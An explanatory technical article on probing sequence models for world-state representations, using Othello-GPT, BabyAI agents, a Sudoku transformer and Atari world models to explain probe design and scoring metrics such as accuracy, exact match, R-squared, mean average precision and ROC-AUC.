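# Metrics and layer selection for probing world-state representations in sequence models

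## How a world state is read from a sequence model's activations

Probing tests what information a neural network represents internally. Researchers record a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. If the probe predicts the fact well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the fact is decodable by that kind of probe. Early studies mostly looked for linguistic facts, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Later studies looked for the world state, which is the true condition of an environment at a given step, such as which discs are on a game board or what is in each cell of a room.

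The networks in these later studies are sequence models, which learn to predict the next item (a word, a move, an action) from the items before it. They are not trained to represent the world. A model might predict moves well from many correlations between moves, which researchers call surface statistics, or it might compute the current state of the board from the moves so far and predict from that. It is hard to tell which from good predictions alone, so researchers examine the model's activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this for the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did it for an agent that walks through a grid of coloured objects in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, and Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) for Sudoku in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*.

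### Tokens, layers and activations

A sequence model takes its input as tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and it can be a move in a game model or an action such as "turn left" in a model of an agent.

All three studies use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes numbers from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for one token after one layer is called an activation, so a six-layer model produces 240 activations for a 40-token sequence. The model uses the newest token's activation after the top layer to compute a score for every possible next token.

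Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at the tenth move can depend only on moves one to ten. Anything a probe recovers from that activation therefore comes from those moves.

The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. For probing, researchers then freeze the weights so that they don't change while the probe learns. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio, who worked with image classifiers, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once. The comparison holds only if the probe doesn't change what it measures, which freezing the weights guarantees.

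### The pipeline, step by step

Belinkov (2021) defines probing formally in *Probing Classifiers*. The original model f maps an input x to a prediction, and f_l(x) is the model's activations at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. In a world-state study, z is some part of the board.

1. The researcher runs the frozen model on a recorded sequence, say an agent's first five actions on the way to a grey key.
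2. At a chosen token t, the researcher stores the activation after every layer l.
3. A simulator replays the same actions and returns the true state at that step. This state becomes the label of the stored activations.
4. For each layer the researcher trains a separate probe, which adjusts its own weights so as to give high probability to the true label. A six-layer model needs six such probes for every target.
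5. The researcher scores each probe on sequences that it did not train on.

The score takes a different form for positions than for object types and colours. A high score alone does not show that the model uses the feature. Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), a function of the probe, the model, the data that trained the model and the data that trained the probe. A change in any of the four can change the score, so scores can differ even when the model is the same.

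It is useful to train a probe at every layer because layers can hold the same information in different forms, and a probe's accuracy depends on the form. Alain and Bengio start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no step of processing can add information about the original input, though it can make that information easier to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could react in time only to the picture. In a transformer, the inequality applies to all the tokens of a layer taken together. A single token's activation can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

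Step 5 requires unseen data because a probe with enough adjustable weights can memorise the label of each training example, and its training score then reflects the probe's capacity. Alain and Bengio warn that measurements from such an overfitted probe would be meaningless. The usual remedy is to divide the data into a training set for fitting the probe's weights, a validation set for guiding choices such as when to stop training, and a test set held out for the final score. Yun and colleagues use all three, while Li and colleagues use only the first two and report errors on the validation set.

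The choice of split also matters. Li and colleagues split pairs of activation and tile state at random, so two neighbouring positions from the same game can end up on opposite sides of the split. Splitting by whole games would be stricter.

### Linear probes and two-layer probes

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation per possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities. For a single Othello tile the answers are empty, black and white, and the formula in Li and colleagues' study is

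p = softmax(W x),

where x is the activation, W a table of weights and softmax the function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. An activation of 512 numbers and three answers make 1,536 weights. For a yes-or-no feature, Kniazev and Fijalkow use the two-answer version, logistic regression, which has one weight per number in the activation plus a constant. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out: it has no inferior solutions for the training to get stuck in.

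A two-layer probe, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), inserts an intermediate step:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x)).

The inner weight matrix W₂ computes intermediate sums from the activations, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results. With 128 intermediate sums, for example, the probe for one tile has 65,920 weights.

A two-layer probe can detect some features that a linear probe cannot. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the feature is present when exactly one of them is 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of a and b separates those cases from the others. A two-layer probe can compute ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which is 1 when the numbers differ and 0 when they agree.

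Li and colleagues note that in Othello, whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, because a disc never leaves the board once placed. A disc's colour generally isn't, because later moves can flip it. If a linear probe can read colours accurately from an activation, the model has already computed the nonlinear part of the mapping from moves to colours. A two-layer probe may compute some of that part itself, but it is still useful because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

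### Why researchers use synthetic worlds

Step 3 of the pipeline needs the true state at every step of thousands or millions of sequences. Ordinary text has no such record. A news article, for example, doesn't list where each person stood after each sentence, and annotators who tried to add this would disagree. In a game or a grid world, a short program can compute the state exactly. Yun and colleagues chose BabyAI partly because the first layout and the actions determine every later layout. They could also generate as much data as they liked.

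In a synthetic world, the researcher also controls the model's input, deciding which parts of the state the model receives and which it would have to compute. The drawback is that models trained this way differ from the ones people use, and Li and colleagues leave open how far their findings carry over to models trained on natural language.

### BabyAI: an agent with and without sight of the board

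*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a platform for studying how agents learn to follow instructions. Its world is a grid in which each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, door, key, ball or box, in one of six colours. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and declare itself done. Instructions are written in a small artificial subset of English. A hand-written bot that searches for shortest paths can solve every level and supplies demonstrations.

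Yun and colleagues used two levels. GoToLocal is a single room of 6 × 6 cells, or 8 × 8 with the walls, where the agent and eight objects start in random places. The instruction names one object to walk to, and the others are distractors. MiniBossLevel has a 9 × 9 grid divided into four rooms with lockable doors between them. Its tasks can have several parts, such as opening a red door and putting a key beside a red ball. For each level, the bot produced one million successful trajectories, each consisting of an instruction and a series of states and actions.

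They trained two versions of a six-layer transformer on these to predict the next action. The Complete-State model receives the instruction, all past actions and every state up to the present, with each state compressed into one token. On the standard platform, the agent gets only the 7 × 7 patch in front of it. The Missing-State model receives only the instruction, the first state and the past actions.

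Yun and colleagues found that training the model on the initial state alone was too hard, because the model lacked the information to make sense of the instructions. In half of the training cases, they therefore added the last state before the agent completes its task. At evaluation, the model gets only the first state. The states between the first and last never enter its input, so the experiment can still address its main question, but the model gets more information in training than "initial layout only" suggests.

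The probe is a two-layer MLP that takes the activation of action token t and predicts state t+1, the board after that action, from which the model must choose its next move. In the Complete-State model's input, the token for state t+1 comes just before action token t, so the answer is already in the context and the probe tests whether the action token's activation retains it. In the Missing-State model, the activation can contain the current board only if the layers have computed it from the first board and the actions since. Yun and colleagues sampled one random step from each trajectory, excluding the first step because the initial state would have given the Missing-State model the answer.

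Two details of the data limit what any score can cover. First, the platform encodes each tile's type, colour and, for doors, whether they are open, closed or locked, but Yun and colleagues describe a cell by type and colour alone. None of their targets records a door's condition or the direction the agent faces, though both matter for choosing an action. Second, unseen trajectories may closely resemble those used in training. Yun and colleagues note that a million trajectories may cover a good part of all possible GoToLocal configurations, so for their navigation test they withheld some combinations of colour and object from training altogether and kept most of the others out of one quadrant of the grid. The same worry applies to probe test data from the same generator.

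### Othello-GPT: a board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc placed early can change colour many times, so the current board depends on the whole history of play.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile except the four in the centre that start out occupied. The model is not given the rules or the board, and the tokens do not show that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained one version on championship games and another on a much larger set of random legal games. The second version's top prediction is an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

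"Emergent World Representations" checks for memorisation by removing from the training data all Othello games that begin with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the game tree. The retrained model still erred in only 0.02% of cases. This rules out recall of whole games, but not reliance on subtler surface statistics. To address that possibility, probes read the activation of the latest move and classify each tile as empty, black or white.

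### The Sudoku transformer: one board, several descriptions

In May 2026, Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of a Sudoku solver. Each of its 729 main tokens places one digit in one cell. A sequence lists the puzzle's clues, a marker that ends them, and then the solver's steps, including failed guesses that the solver takes back. The model is trained to predict only the steps, not the clues. It completes 97.5% of unseen puzzles without an error.

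The linear probes read the activation at the closing marker, after the last clue and before the model places its first digit. The input already lists every filled cell, so the probes test whether a single vector combines the clues, and in what form. By contrast, Othello-GPT has to compute which discs are flipped, and the Missing-State model has to update the agent's position.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tried three descriptions of the Sudoku board. The first set of probes predicts the digit in each cell. The second predicts, for each cell and digit, whether the digit is still a legal candidate there. The third predicts whether a digit already appears in a given row, column or 3 × 3 box, which takes 243 yes-or-no probes, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 units. The full board determines all three descriptions, but they may not be equally easy to decode with a linear probe.

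| | BabyAI models | Othello-GPT | Sudoku transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per activation | 768 | 512 | 576 |
| Training data | 1 million bot trajectories per level | 20 million random games, or 80% of 140,526 championship games | traces for 2.7 million puzzles |
| Type of probe | two-layer | linear and two-layer | linear |
| Data for the probes | 1 million trajectories for training, 100,000 each for validation and test | activation–tile pairs, 80% for training and 20% for validation | 5,120 puzzles for training, 1,280 for scoring |

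## Accuracy for positions and whole boards

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are exactly right. If ŷ_i is the answer to which a probe gives the highest probability in test case i, and y_i is the true answer, then over N cases

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ_i = y_i],

where 1[…] is one when the two match and zero when they don't. It is the usual default score for classifiers in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. It suits an agent's position because the agent always stands in exactly one cell. The same probe can get very different scores, however, depending on whether one answer means a coordinate, a cell or a whole board.

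### The agent's cell as one of 36 answers

Yun and colleagues treat predicting the agent's location in BabyAI as a classification task, with one class for each of the 36 cells inside GoToLocal's walls. A prediction is correct only if the agent is in the cell to which the probe assigns the highest probability.

A uniform random guess would be right 1/36 of the time, or 2.8%. The initial-state baseline, which always names the agent's starting cell, is right 7.4% of the time. It probably beats random guessing because some of the sampled steps come early or follow only turns, which leave the agent where it was. The random-initialisation baseline, a probe on an untrained copy of the model, reaches 10.2%. The untrained model's activations still carry some information about the input, and the probe can also learn which cells agents visit most. Always naming the most common cell would be a useful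 fourth baseline, but the study's tables don't include it. Probes on the trained models score above 97%.

The baselines also vary by environment. The initial-state baseline is 19.1% in MiniBossLevel, perhaps because opening doors and picking things up also leave the agent in place, and 12.1% in a version of GoToLocal that always starts from the same layout. A probe with 20% accuracy would therefore be nearly three times as accurate as the baseline in ordinary GoToLocal but barely better than the baseline in MiniBossLevel.

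### Near misses

An error of one cell lowers accuracy as much as an error of five. If two probes each reach 90%, but the first probe's wrong predictions are always one cell off while the second's are across the room, the first has recovered more about where the agent is. Errors of one cell would also appear if the activation encoded the position one action late. The probe would then be right after every turn and one cell off after every step forward, but accuracy alone would not reveal this pattern.

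One remedy is to train separate classifiers for x and y, each with six possible answers. A prediction with the right column and the wrong row then earns credit for the column. These scores are not comparable with accuracy per cell. If each classifier is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. This figure falls to 80% if they never err together and rises to 90% if they always do. Chance accuracy is also six times higher for one coordinate (1/6, or 16.7%) than for a cell (1/36, or 2.8%).

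Another remedy is the mean distance error, which on a grid is the average number of steps between the predicted and the true cell:

(1/N) Σ (|x̂_i − x_i| + |ŷ_i − y_i|).

If one of the two 90% accurate probes is off by one cell when it is wrong and the other is off by five, their mean distance errors are 0.1 and 0.5 cells. But a probe that is off by one cell half the time also has a mean distance error of 0.5 cells, and it is only 50% accurate.

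Distance error needs its own baselines too. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the 36 cells, random guesses are off by 3.9 steps on average, and always guessing one of the four central cells reduces this to 3.0. Both strategies are right 2.8% of the time. A probe can therefore reduce its distance error by favouring the middle of the room without locating the agent any better. A small error can also matter a lot, since one cell may separate the agent from the key it has to pick up, or a wall may stand between two cells that are close on the map. Reporting accuracy and distance error together avoids most of these problems.

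### R-squared for continuous coordinates

When a coordinate can take any value in a range, almost no prediction is exactly right, so accuracy is of little use. Researchers instead train a regressor, a probe that outputs a number, and usually score it by R-squared, also known as the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)².

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always predicting the mean ȳ. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe that does only as well as predicting the mean. On unseen data it can be negative, which means the probe does worse than predicting the mean.

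*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, March 2026) used R² to score linear probes on two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong from recorded play. IRIS compresses each 64 × 64 frame into 16 tokens and predicts the following tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise step by step. Zhang trained the probes on 10,000 frames per game to predict the true positions of the ball and paddle, taken from the game's memory, and scored them with five-fold cross-validation.

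Probes for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout reach an R² of 0.84 to 0.85 across IRIS's transformer layers, and the encoder that produces the tokens already reaches 0.83. The vertical position is harder to decode, with an R² of 0.58 at the best layer. DIAMOND's best scores are similar, at 0.81 for horizontal position and 0.57 for vertical, but some of its early stages score as low as −1.45. In Pong, linear probes for ball position reach 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND. Zhang also intervened on the activations to test whether the models use these coordinates, which R² does not measure.

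These R² values are easier to interpret as distances. The typical (root-mean-square) error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the true coordinate. If the ball's positions were spread evenly over the 64 pixels of a frame, an R² of 0.85 would mean a typical error of about 7 pixels, 0.58 about 12 pixels, and 0.97 about 3 pixels.

R² also depends strongly on the spread of the data. By the same conversion, a 7-pixel error would give an R² of only 0.40 if the ball stayed within half the frame. Zhang plausibly suggests that the ball is easier to track in Pong because the screen is simpler, with no bricks. But a wider spread of ball positions would also raise R², and R² alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

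Controls are needed to interpret these scores. A linear probe on the raw pixels gets −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, so that coordinate is much easier to read from IRIS's representations than from the pixels. But for the paddle, raw pixels already give 0.9989, so IRIS's 0.9994 is almost no improvement.

A constant prediction is also a weak baseline when the state changes slowly. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) probed a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions. They chose R² because both the actions and the environment are continuous. The scene barely changes from one step to the next, so a probe could get a positive R² for the next state just by decoding the current one. They therefore trained their probes to predict the change in the state over the next 1, 3, 10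 or 30 steps. The initial-state baseline in BabyAI guards against the same problem.

Coordinates in a computer game can also be treated as classes. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) trains a separate linear classifier for each state variable to choose among the 256 values that one byte of the console's memory can hold. It excludes variables that hardly vary, which a constant guess would predict well, and reports F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses. As with BabyAI's cells, a prediction one value away from the truth counts as just as wrong as one at the far end of the screen.

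### From single tiles to whole boards

Li and colleagues score their Othello probes tile by tile. Always answering "empty" is right 52.95% of the time, well above the one in three that three possible answers might suggest. Their best probe errs on 1.7% of tiles, so its accuracy is 98.3%. That might seem to imply that nearly every board is right, but a board has 64 tiles. If the errors were independent, the share of boards without any error would be

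0.983⁶⁴ ≈ 0.33.

Only about a third of the boards would be fully correct, and the average board would have 1.1 wrong tiles.

The errors are not independent, so this figure only illustrates the gap between accuracy per tile and exact match, which counts a board as right only if every tile is right. All 64 predictions come from the same activation, and one move can flip a whole line of discs, so a missed flip may make several tiles wrong at once. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy is lower just after a tile changes state and again after it has stayed in the same state for a long time. With an error rate of 1.7% per tile, the share of correct boards could range from zero, if every board has at least one wrong tile, to 98.3%, if the errors all fall on boards where every tile is wrong.

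Several studies report both kinds of score for a model's own outputs, though not for probes. *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) describes a system that reads chess positions from images. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to output the full state of a chess game after every move as 75 labels, one for each of the 64 squares and 11 for facts such as whose turn it is. The Sudoku transformer of Kniazev and Fijalkow fills in grids of 81 cells. The table compares the measured exact match with the value expected if errors were independent.

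| | Accuracy per item | Items | Exact match if errors were independent | Measured exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, best probe | 98.3% | 64 tiles | 33% | none reported |
| Chess positions from images | 99.57% | 64 squares | 76% | 76.61% |
| Chess states from moves, smallest SLiCE network | 98.22% | 75 labels | 26% | 41.23% |
| Sudoku transformer | 98.4% | 81 cells | 27% | 97.5% |

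Errors in reading chess images behave almost as if they were independent, and a board with any mistake has only 1.2 wrong squares on average. In Sudoku, errors cluster heavily. The two Sudoku figures together imply that about 64% of the cells in a failed grid are wrong, presumably because an early mistake spoils many later placements. SLiCE, a recurrent network that tracks chess games by updating a running summary after each move, shows clustering between these two cases. Othello probes also have to follow a game move by move, so their exact match is probably above 33%, but we can't tell how far above from the per-tile error.

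The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. When Walker and Lyons tested their smallest networks on games of random legal moves, SLiCE got 92.21% of labels right and Mamba-3, another recurrent type, got 91.57%. But Mamba-3 got more whole states right, 5.66% against 4.14%. The unit can also be the whole game. The SLiCE network that gets 41.23% of states right on human games gets every state right in only 0.16% of those games.

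Exact match has the opposite weakness, because a board scores zero whether it has one wrong cell or fifty. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a starting grid, a set of rules and a list of events, and asked for the final grid of about 250 cells. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar exact-match scores. But on the 84 tasks where both returned a valid but wrong grid, the median number of wrong cells was 14 for Kimi and 67 for MiniMax.

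Xu and colleagues also distinguish between errors on cells whose final value differs from the starting grid and errors on cells whose final value matches it. The same split would be useful for probes. On a board that changes little, copying the starting grid gives high per-cell accuracy, and only the changed cells show whether the model has tracked events.

An exact-match score should also state which answers must all be correct. Kniazev and Fijalkow's candidate probes give nine yes-or-no answers per Sudoku cell, and the cell counts as correct only if all nine are. With independent errors, 99% accuracy per answer would give 91% per cell. Their probes for the digit in a cell need only one correct choice among nine. The study plots both scores on one axis, although the candidate score is stricter.

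Accuracy per cell also works poorly when most cells share one value. In a GoToLocal room, eight objects and the agent occupy nine of the 36 inner cells. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be right 75% of the time without finding any objects. For this reason, Yun and colleagues use accuracy for the agent's location but not for object types and colours.

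## Mean average precision for object type and colour

For object types and colours, Yun and colleagues report mean average precision (mAP) instead of accuracy. Average precision (AP) scores a single class, such as "key". If all cells are listed from highest to lowest by the probability the probe gives to "key", AP measures how close the real keys are to the top of the list. mAP is the unweighted mean of AP over the classes, so a class that fills one cell per board counts as much as one that fills 27.

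Accuracy is less informative for rarer objects. Suppose a room of 36 cells contains one ball. A probe that predicts "ball" for the correct cell on 90% of boards, but also for 5% of the other cells, classifies about 94.9% of cells correctly. A probe that never predicts "ball" has a higher accuracy, about 97.2%, even though the first probe usually finds the ball.

### Precision, recall and AP

Precision is the share of a probe's "ball" answers that are right. Recall is the share of real balls that it finds. If TP is the number of right "ball" answers, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of balls the probe misses, then

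precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

The probe above has a recall of 0.9. On an average board it gives 0.9 right "ball" answers and 1.75 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.34. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a similar example with 20 cases. The classifier gets 60% of the positive cases and 60% of the negative cases right, so its accuracy is 0.6 whatever the mix. Its precision is 0.6 when ten of the cases are positive and 0.33 when five are.

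Both measures depend on how confident the probe must be before it answers "ball". A strict threshold usually means high precision and low recall, and a lenient threshold means the opposite. AP avoids the choice by using every threshold in turn. Starting at the top of the sorted list, the threshold moves down one score at a time, and each step n gives a precision P_n and a recall R_n for the cells above it. Then

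AP = Σ (R_n − R_{n−1}) P_n.

scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* uses this formula. Recall rises only at ranks that hold a true case, so AP is the average of the precisions at those ranks. It equals 1 if every true case ranks above every false one.

### Ten cells worked through

The table shows a small board with two keys, one ball and seven empty cells, and the probabilities that an imaginary probe gives to each class.

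| Cell | True content | P(key) | P(ball) | P(empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | key | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | key | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| C | ball | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| D | empty | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| E | empty | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| F to J (each) | empty | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

By their probability of being a key, the cells come in the order A, C, D, B and then the rest. The real keys are at ranks 1 and 4. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, and each key adds half of the recall:

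AP(key) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

For "ball" the order begins A, E, C. The only ball is at rank 3, where precision is 1/3, so its AP is 0.33. For "empty", the first six cells really are empty, key B comes seventh, and the last empty cell, D, comes eighth. Precision is 1 for six of the seven empty cells and 7/8 for the last, which gives an AP of 0.98. The mean of the three is

mAP = (0.75 + 0.33 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.69.

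A probe that always predicts "empty" is right about seven cells, so its accuracy is 0.70. The probe in the table is only slightly more accurate, giving its highest probability to the right class in eight cells. But its mAP is 0.69, while the constant probe's is 0.33. The difference comes from keys and balls. The probe in the table classifies only one of the three objects correctly, but it ranks the other two above most empty cells, and AP gives partial credit for that.

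Scikit-learn's default is the unweighted mean, called "macro". Its "weighted" option weights each class by its number of true cases. In the example, this raises the probe's score to 0.87 and the constant probe's to 0.54, because "empty" now has 70% of the weight. A paper that reports a mean of average precisions should therefore specify which mean it uses.

### The chance level of mAP

If a probe gives every cell the same probability for a class, its AP for that class equals the class's prevalence π_k, the share of all cells that belong to it. The cells are all tied, so the only threshold to consider includes all of them. Recall therefore goes from 0 to 1 in one step, and precision at that step is π_k. In the example, the three AP values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and their mean is the constant probe's 0.33.

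If every cell belongs to exactly one of K classes, the prevalences add up to one. The mean is then

mAP = (π_1 + … + π_K) / K = 1/K,

however unequal the classes are. With six classes chance is 16.7%, and with seven it is 14.3%. The AP of a single class has no such fixed reference point. An AP of 0.5 is poor for a class that covers half of the cells and very good for one that covers 1%.

The 1/K rule does not hold when classes overlap. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four language models to predict what type of event would come next in a story the model was writing. An event could change a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story, and 35.7% of events did more than one of these. Jung and colleagues scored the probes, and chose the layer, by Macro-AP, the mean of the three average precisions. The three labels apply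 to 54.5%, 25.8% and 58.1% of events, so constant predictions should score about 0.46, well above the 1/K value of 0.33. Gemma's Macro-AP for the next event is 0.754, which is 0.282 above the constant baseline. If the labels had been exclusive, the same score would have been 0.42 above chance.

Small samples also raise the AP expected by chance. Suppose a probe gives ten cells different random probabilities, and only one cell contains a ball. The ball is equally likely to land at any rank, so the expected AP is the average of 1/1, 1/2, …, 1/10, which is 0.29, nearly three times the prevalence of 0.10. For one ball among 36 cells, the expected AP is 0.12 and the prevalence is 0.03. The excess disappears when a list contains many true cases, so it matters only if researchers compute AP for each board and then average.

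### Baselines that give no probabilities

Some predictors name one class per cell and give no probabilities. The initial-state baseline is an example, since it copies the type and colour that each cell had at the start. For such hard predictions, the list for a class has only two levels. The cells the baseline assigns to the class are tied at the top, and all others are tied at the bottom. The first threshold gives the baseline's ordinary precision P and recall R. The next admits every cell, so recall becomes 1 and precision falls to the prevalence π. Putting both into the formula gives

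AP = R · P + (1 − R) · π.

Keeping only the top answer for each cell lowers the mAP of the probe in the table from 0.69 to 0.49, although the answers themselves don't change. "Key" is the top answer only for cell A, so P = 1, R = 0.5 and AP = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, down from 0.75. "Ball" is never the top answer, so its AP drops from 0.33 to 0.10. "Empty" is the top answer for nine cells, seven of them correctly, and its AP drops from 0.98 to 0.78.

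A comparison between a probe with graded probabilities and a baseline without them therefore favours the probe. Part of its lead may come from having probabilities that reflect uncertainty. To make the comparison fairer, researchers can score the probe's top answers by the same formula as the baseline, or give the baseline probabilities of its own. For a cell that starts out empty, for example, the baseline's probability of a key could be the share of such cells in the training data that later contain one.

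Scores for hard predictions also depend on the software. AP is one way of measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compares ten tools that compute this area. For a classifier that only labelled each blood cell as a CD4+ T cell (a type of immune cell) or not, the tools gave six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of 13 teams came first, tenth or last depending on the tool and its settings.

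The main cause is how the tools treat tied cases. AP connects the points of the curve with steps, which generally gave the lowest values. Some tools draw straight lines instead, and some always start the curve at a precision of 1. A tool that does both gives a constant prediction a score of (1 + π)/2 rather than π, so always answering "empty" in the ten-cell example would score 0.67 instead of 0.33. One tool ranks tied cases by their order in the input file. Version 0.19 of scikit-learn replaced straight lines with steps in its AP function, but users can still compute the straight-line area with its other functions. Chen and colleagues recommend that papers report the tool, its version and the method it uses.

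### The four BabyAI scores

Yun and colleagues use mAP for four targets. Board-Type and Board-Color cover the type and colour of every cell on the grid. Neighbor-Type and Neighbor-Color cover only the 3 × 3 block of cells around the agent. Yun and colleagues presume that this block matters more for choosing the next action. It also changes whenever the agent moves, whereas most of the board stays the same.

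| Score | Cells | Classes in GoToLocal | Classes in MiniBossLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-Type | whole grid | 6 | 7 |
| Board-Color | whole grid | 6 | 6 |
| Neighbor-Type | 3 × 3 around the agent | 6 | 7 |
| Neighbor-Color | 3 × 3 around the agent | 6 | 6 |

The paper does not state how the calculation combines cells, how it treats ties or exactly which classes it includes, and each of these choices can change the scores.

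One could pool the cells of all test boards into a single list per class, or compute AP separately for each grid position or each board and then average. Pooling raises a probe's score for learning the parts of the map that never change. For example, GoToLocal's 8 × 8 grid has 28 wall cells, always around the edge. If "wall" is one of the six types and a probe has learned only where the walls are, its AP for "wall" is 1. Its AP for each of the other five types is that type's share of the 36 inner cells, and those shares add up to 1. The mAP is therefore (1 + 1)/6 = 33.3%, twice the chance level, without any information about the particular board. If one computed AP separately for each position, learning the fixed map would not raise the score.

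Probes on untrained models score only 24.4% and 27.4% on Board-Type. Such a probe could easily learn where the walls are, because they are in the same places on all its training boards. The scores therefore suggest that Yun and colleagues did not pool all 64 cells with "wall" as a class. They may have left the walls out, as they did for the agent's location.

But then it is unclear what the sixth type is. The paper does not list the six types, and keys, balls, boxes, the agent and the background make only five. If "wall" stayed on the list but wall cells were excluded, it would have no true cases, and its AP would depend on a convention. Jung and colleagues, for instance, assign an AP of 0 to a label with no true cases and 1 to a label that applies to every case. Under that convention, a perfect probe could reach at most 5/6, or 83.3%, on six types. If the average included only the types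 that occur, a perfect probe could reach 100%.

Objects in BabyAI come in six colours, and the paper counts six colour classes, so empty cells have no class of their own. The calculation must either omit those cells or assign them one of the six colours. If it assigns them a colour, that class consists mostly of empty cells and is much easier to predict than the other five.

A small experiment in the paper's appendix offers some evidence. Yun and colleagues here add a score for whether each neighbouring cell is occupied. Every trajectory starts from the same layout, so a baseline that copies the agent's starting surroundings gives the same answer every time. It scores 50.0% for occupancy and 16.7% for colour, which match the chance levels of 1/2 and 1/6 for two and six exclusive classes.

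For type, however, the same baseline scores 32.8%, almost twice 1/6. The agent may explain this, since it always occupies the centre of the block. If it starts among empty cells, the baseline answers "agent" for the centre, which is always right, and "background" for the eight cells around it. Pooling the nine cells then gives an AP of 1 for "agent" and an mAP between 31.5% and 33.3%, depending on how many of the surrounding cells are still empty later, and the reported figure is in that range. But this can't be the whole explanation. The agent's own cell counts as occupied, so the same reasoning would put the occupancy score above 50%. It would also fit the colour score only if the agent and the empty cells belonged to the same colour class.

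### ROC-AUC and the dispute about imbalance

The best-known alternative to AP is the area under the ROC curve, or ROC-AUC. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of cells outside the class that the probe wrongly assigns to it. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen cell in the class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cell outside it, with ties counting as half. In the ten-cell example, there are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair a key with a cell that isn't a key, and the key ranks higher in 14 of them, so ROC-AUC for keys is 0.875. The average over the three classes is 0.87.

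Constant scores give 0.5 regardless of prevalence or the number of classes. This makes it easier to compare environments such as GoToLocal and MiniBossLevel, whose chance levels for type differ under mAP.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can mislead when positive cases are rare. The false positive rate divides the number of false positives by the number of negative cases, so it can stay low even when there are many false positives. The ball probe from the start of this section has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, which looks excellent on a ROC plot. But two of every three cells it labels as a ball are something else, which precision measures and the ROC plot doesn't show.

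Many researchers have concluded that the area under the precision-recall curve is simply the better measure for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They show that the two areas differ in how they weigh mistakes:

ROC-AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / S(t)].

Here AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, t is the score of a randomly drawn true case, FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and S(t) is the share of all cases that score above t. S(t) is small near the top of the list, so dividing by it makes false positives there lower AUPRC more than false positives further down.

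For example, if a ranked list of ten cells has keys at ranks 2 and 5, AP is 0.45 and ROC-AUC is 0.75. Moving the higher key from rank 2 to rank 1 raises AP by 0.25, while moving the lower one from rank 5 to rank 4 raises it by only 0.05. Either change raises ROC-AUC by 0.0625.

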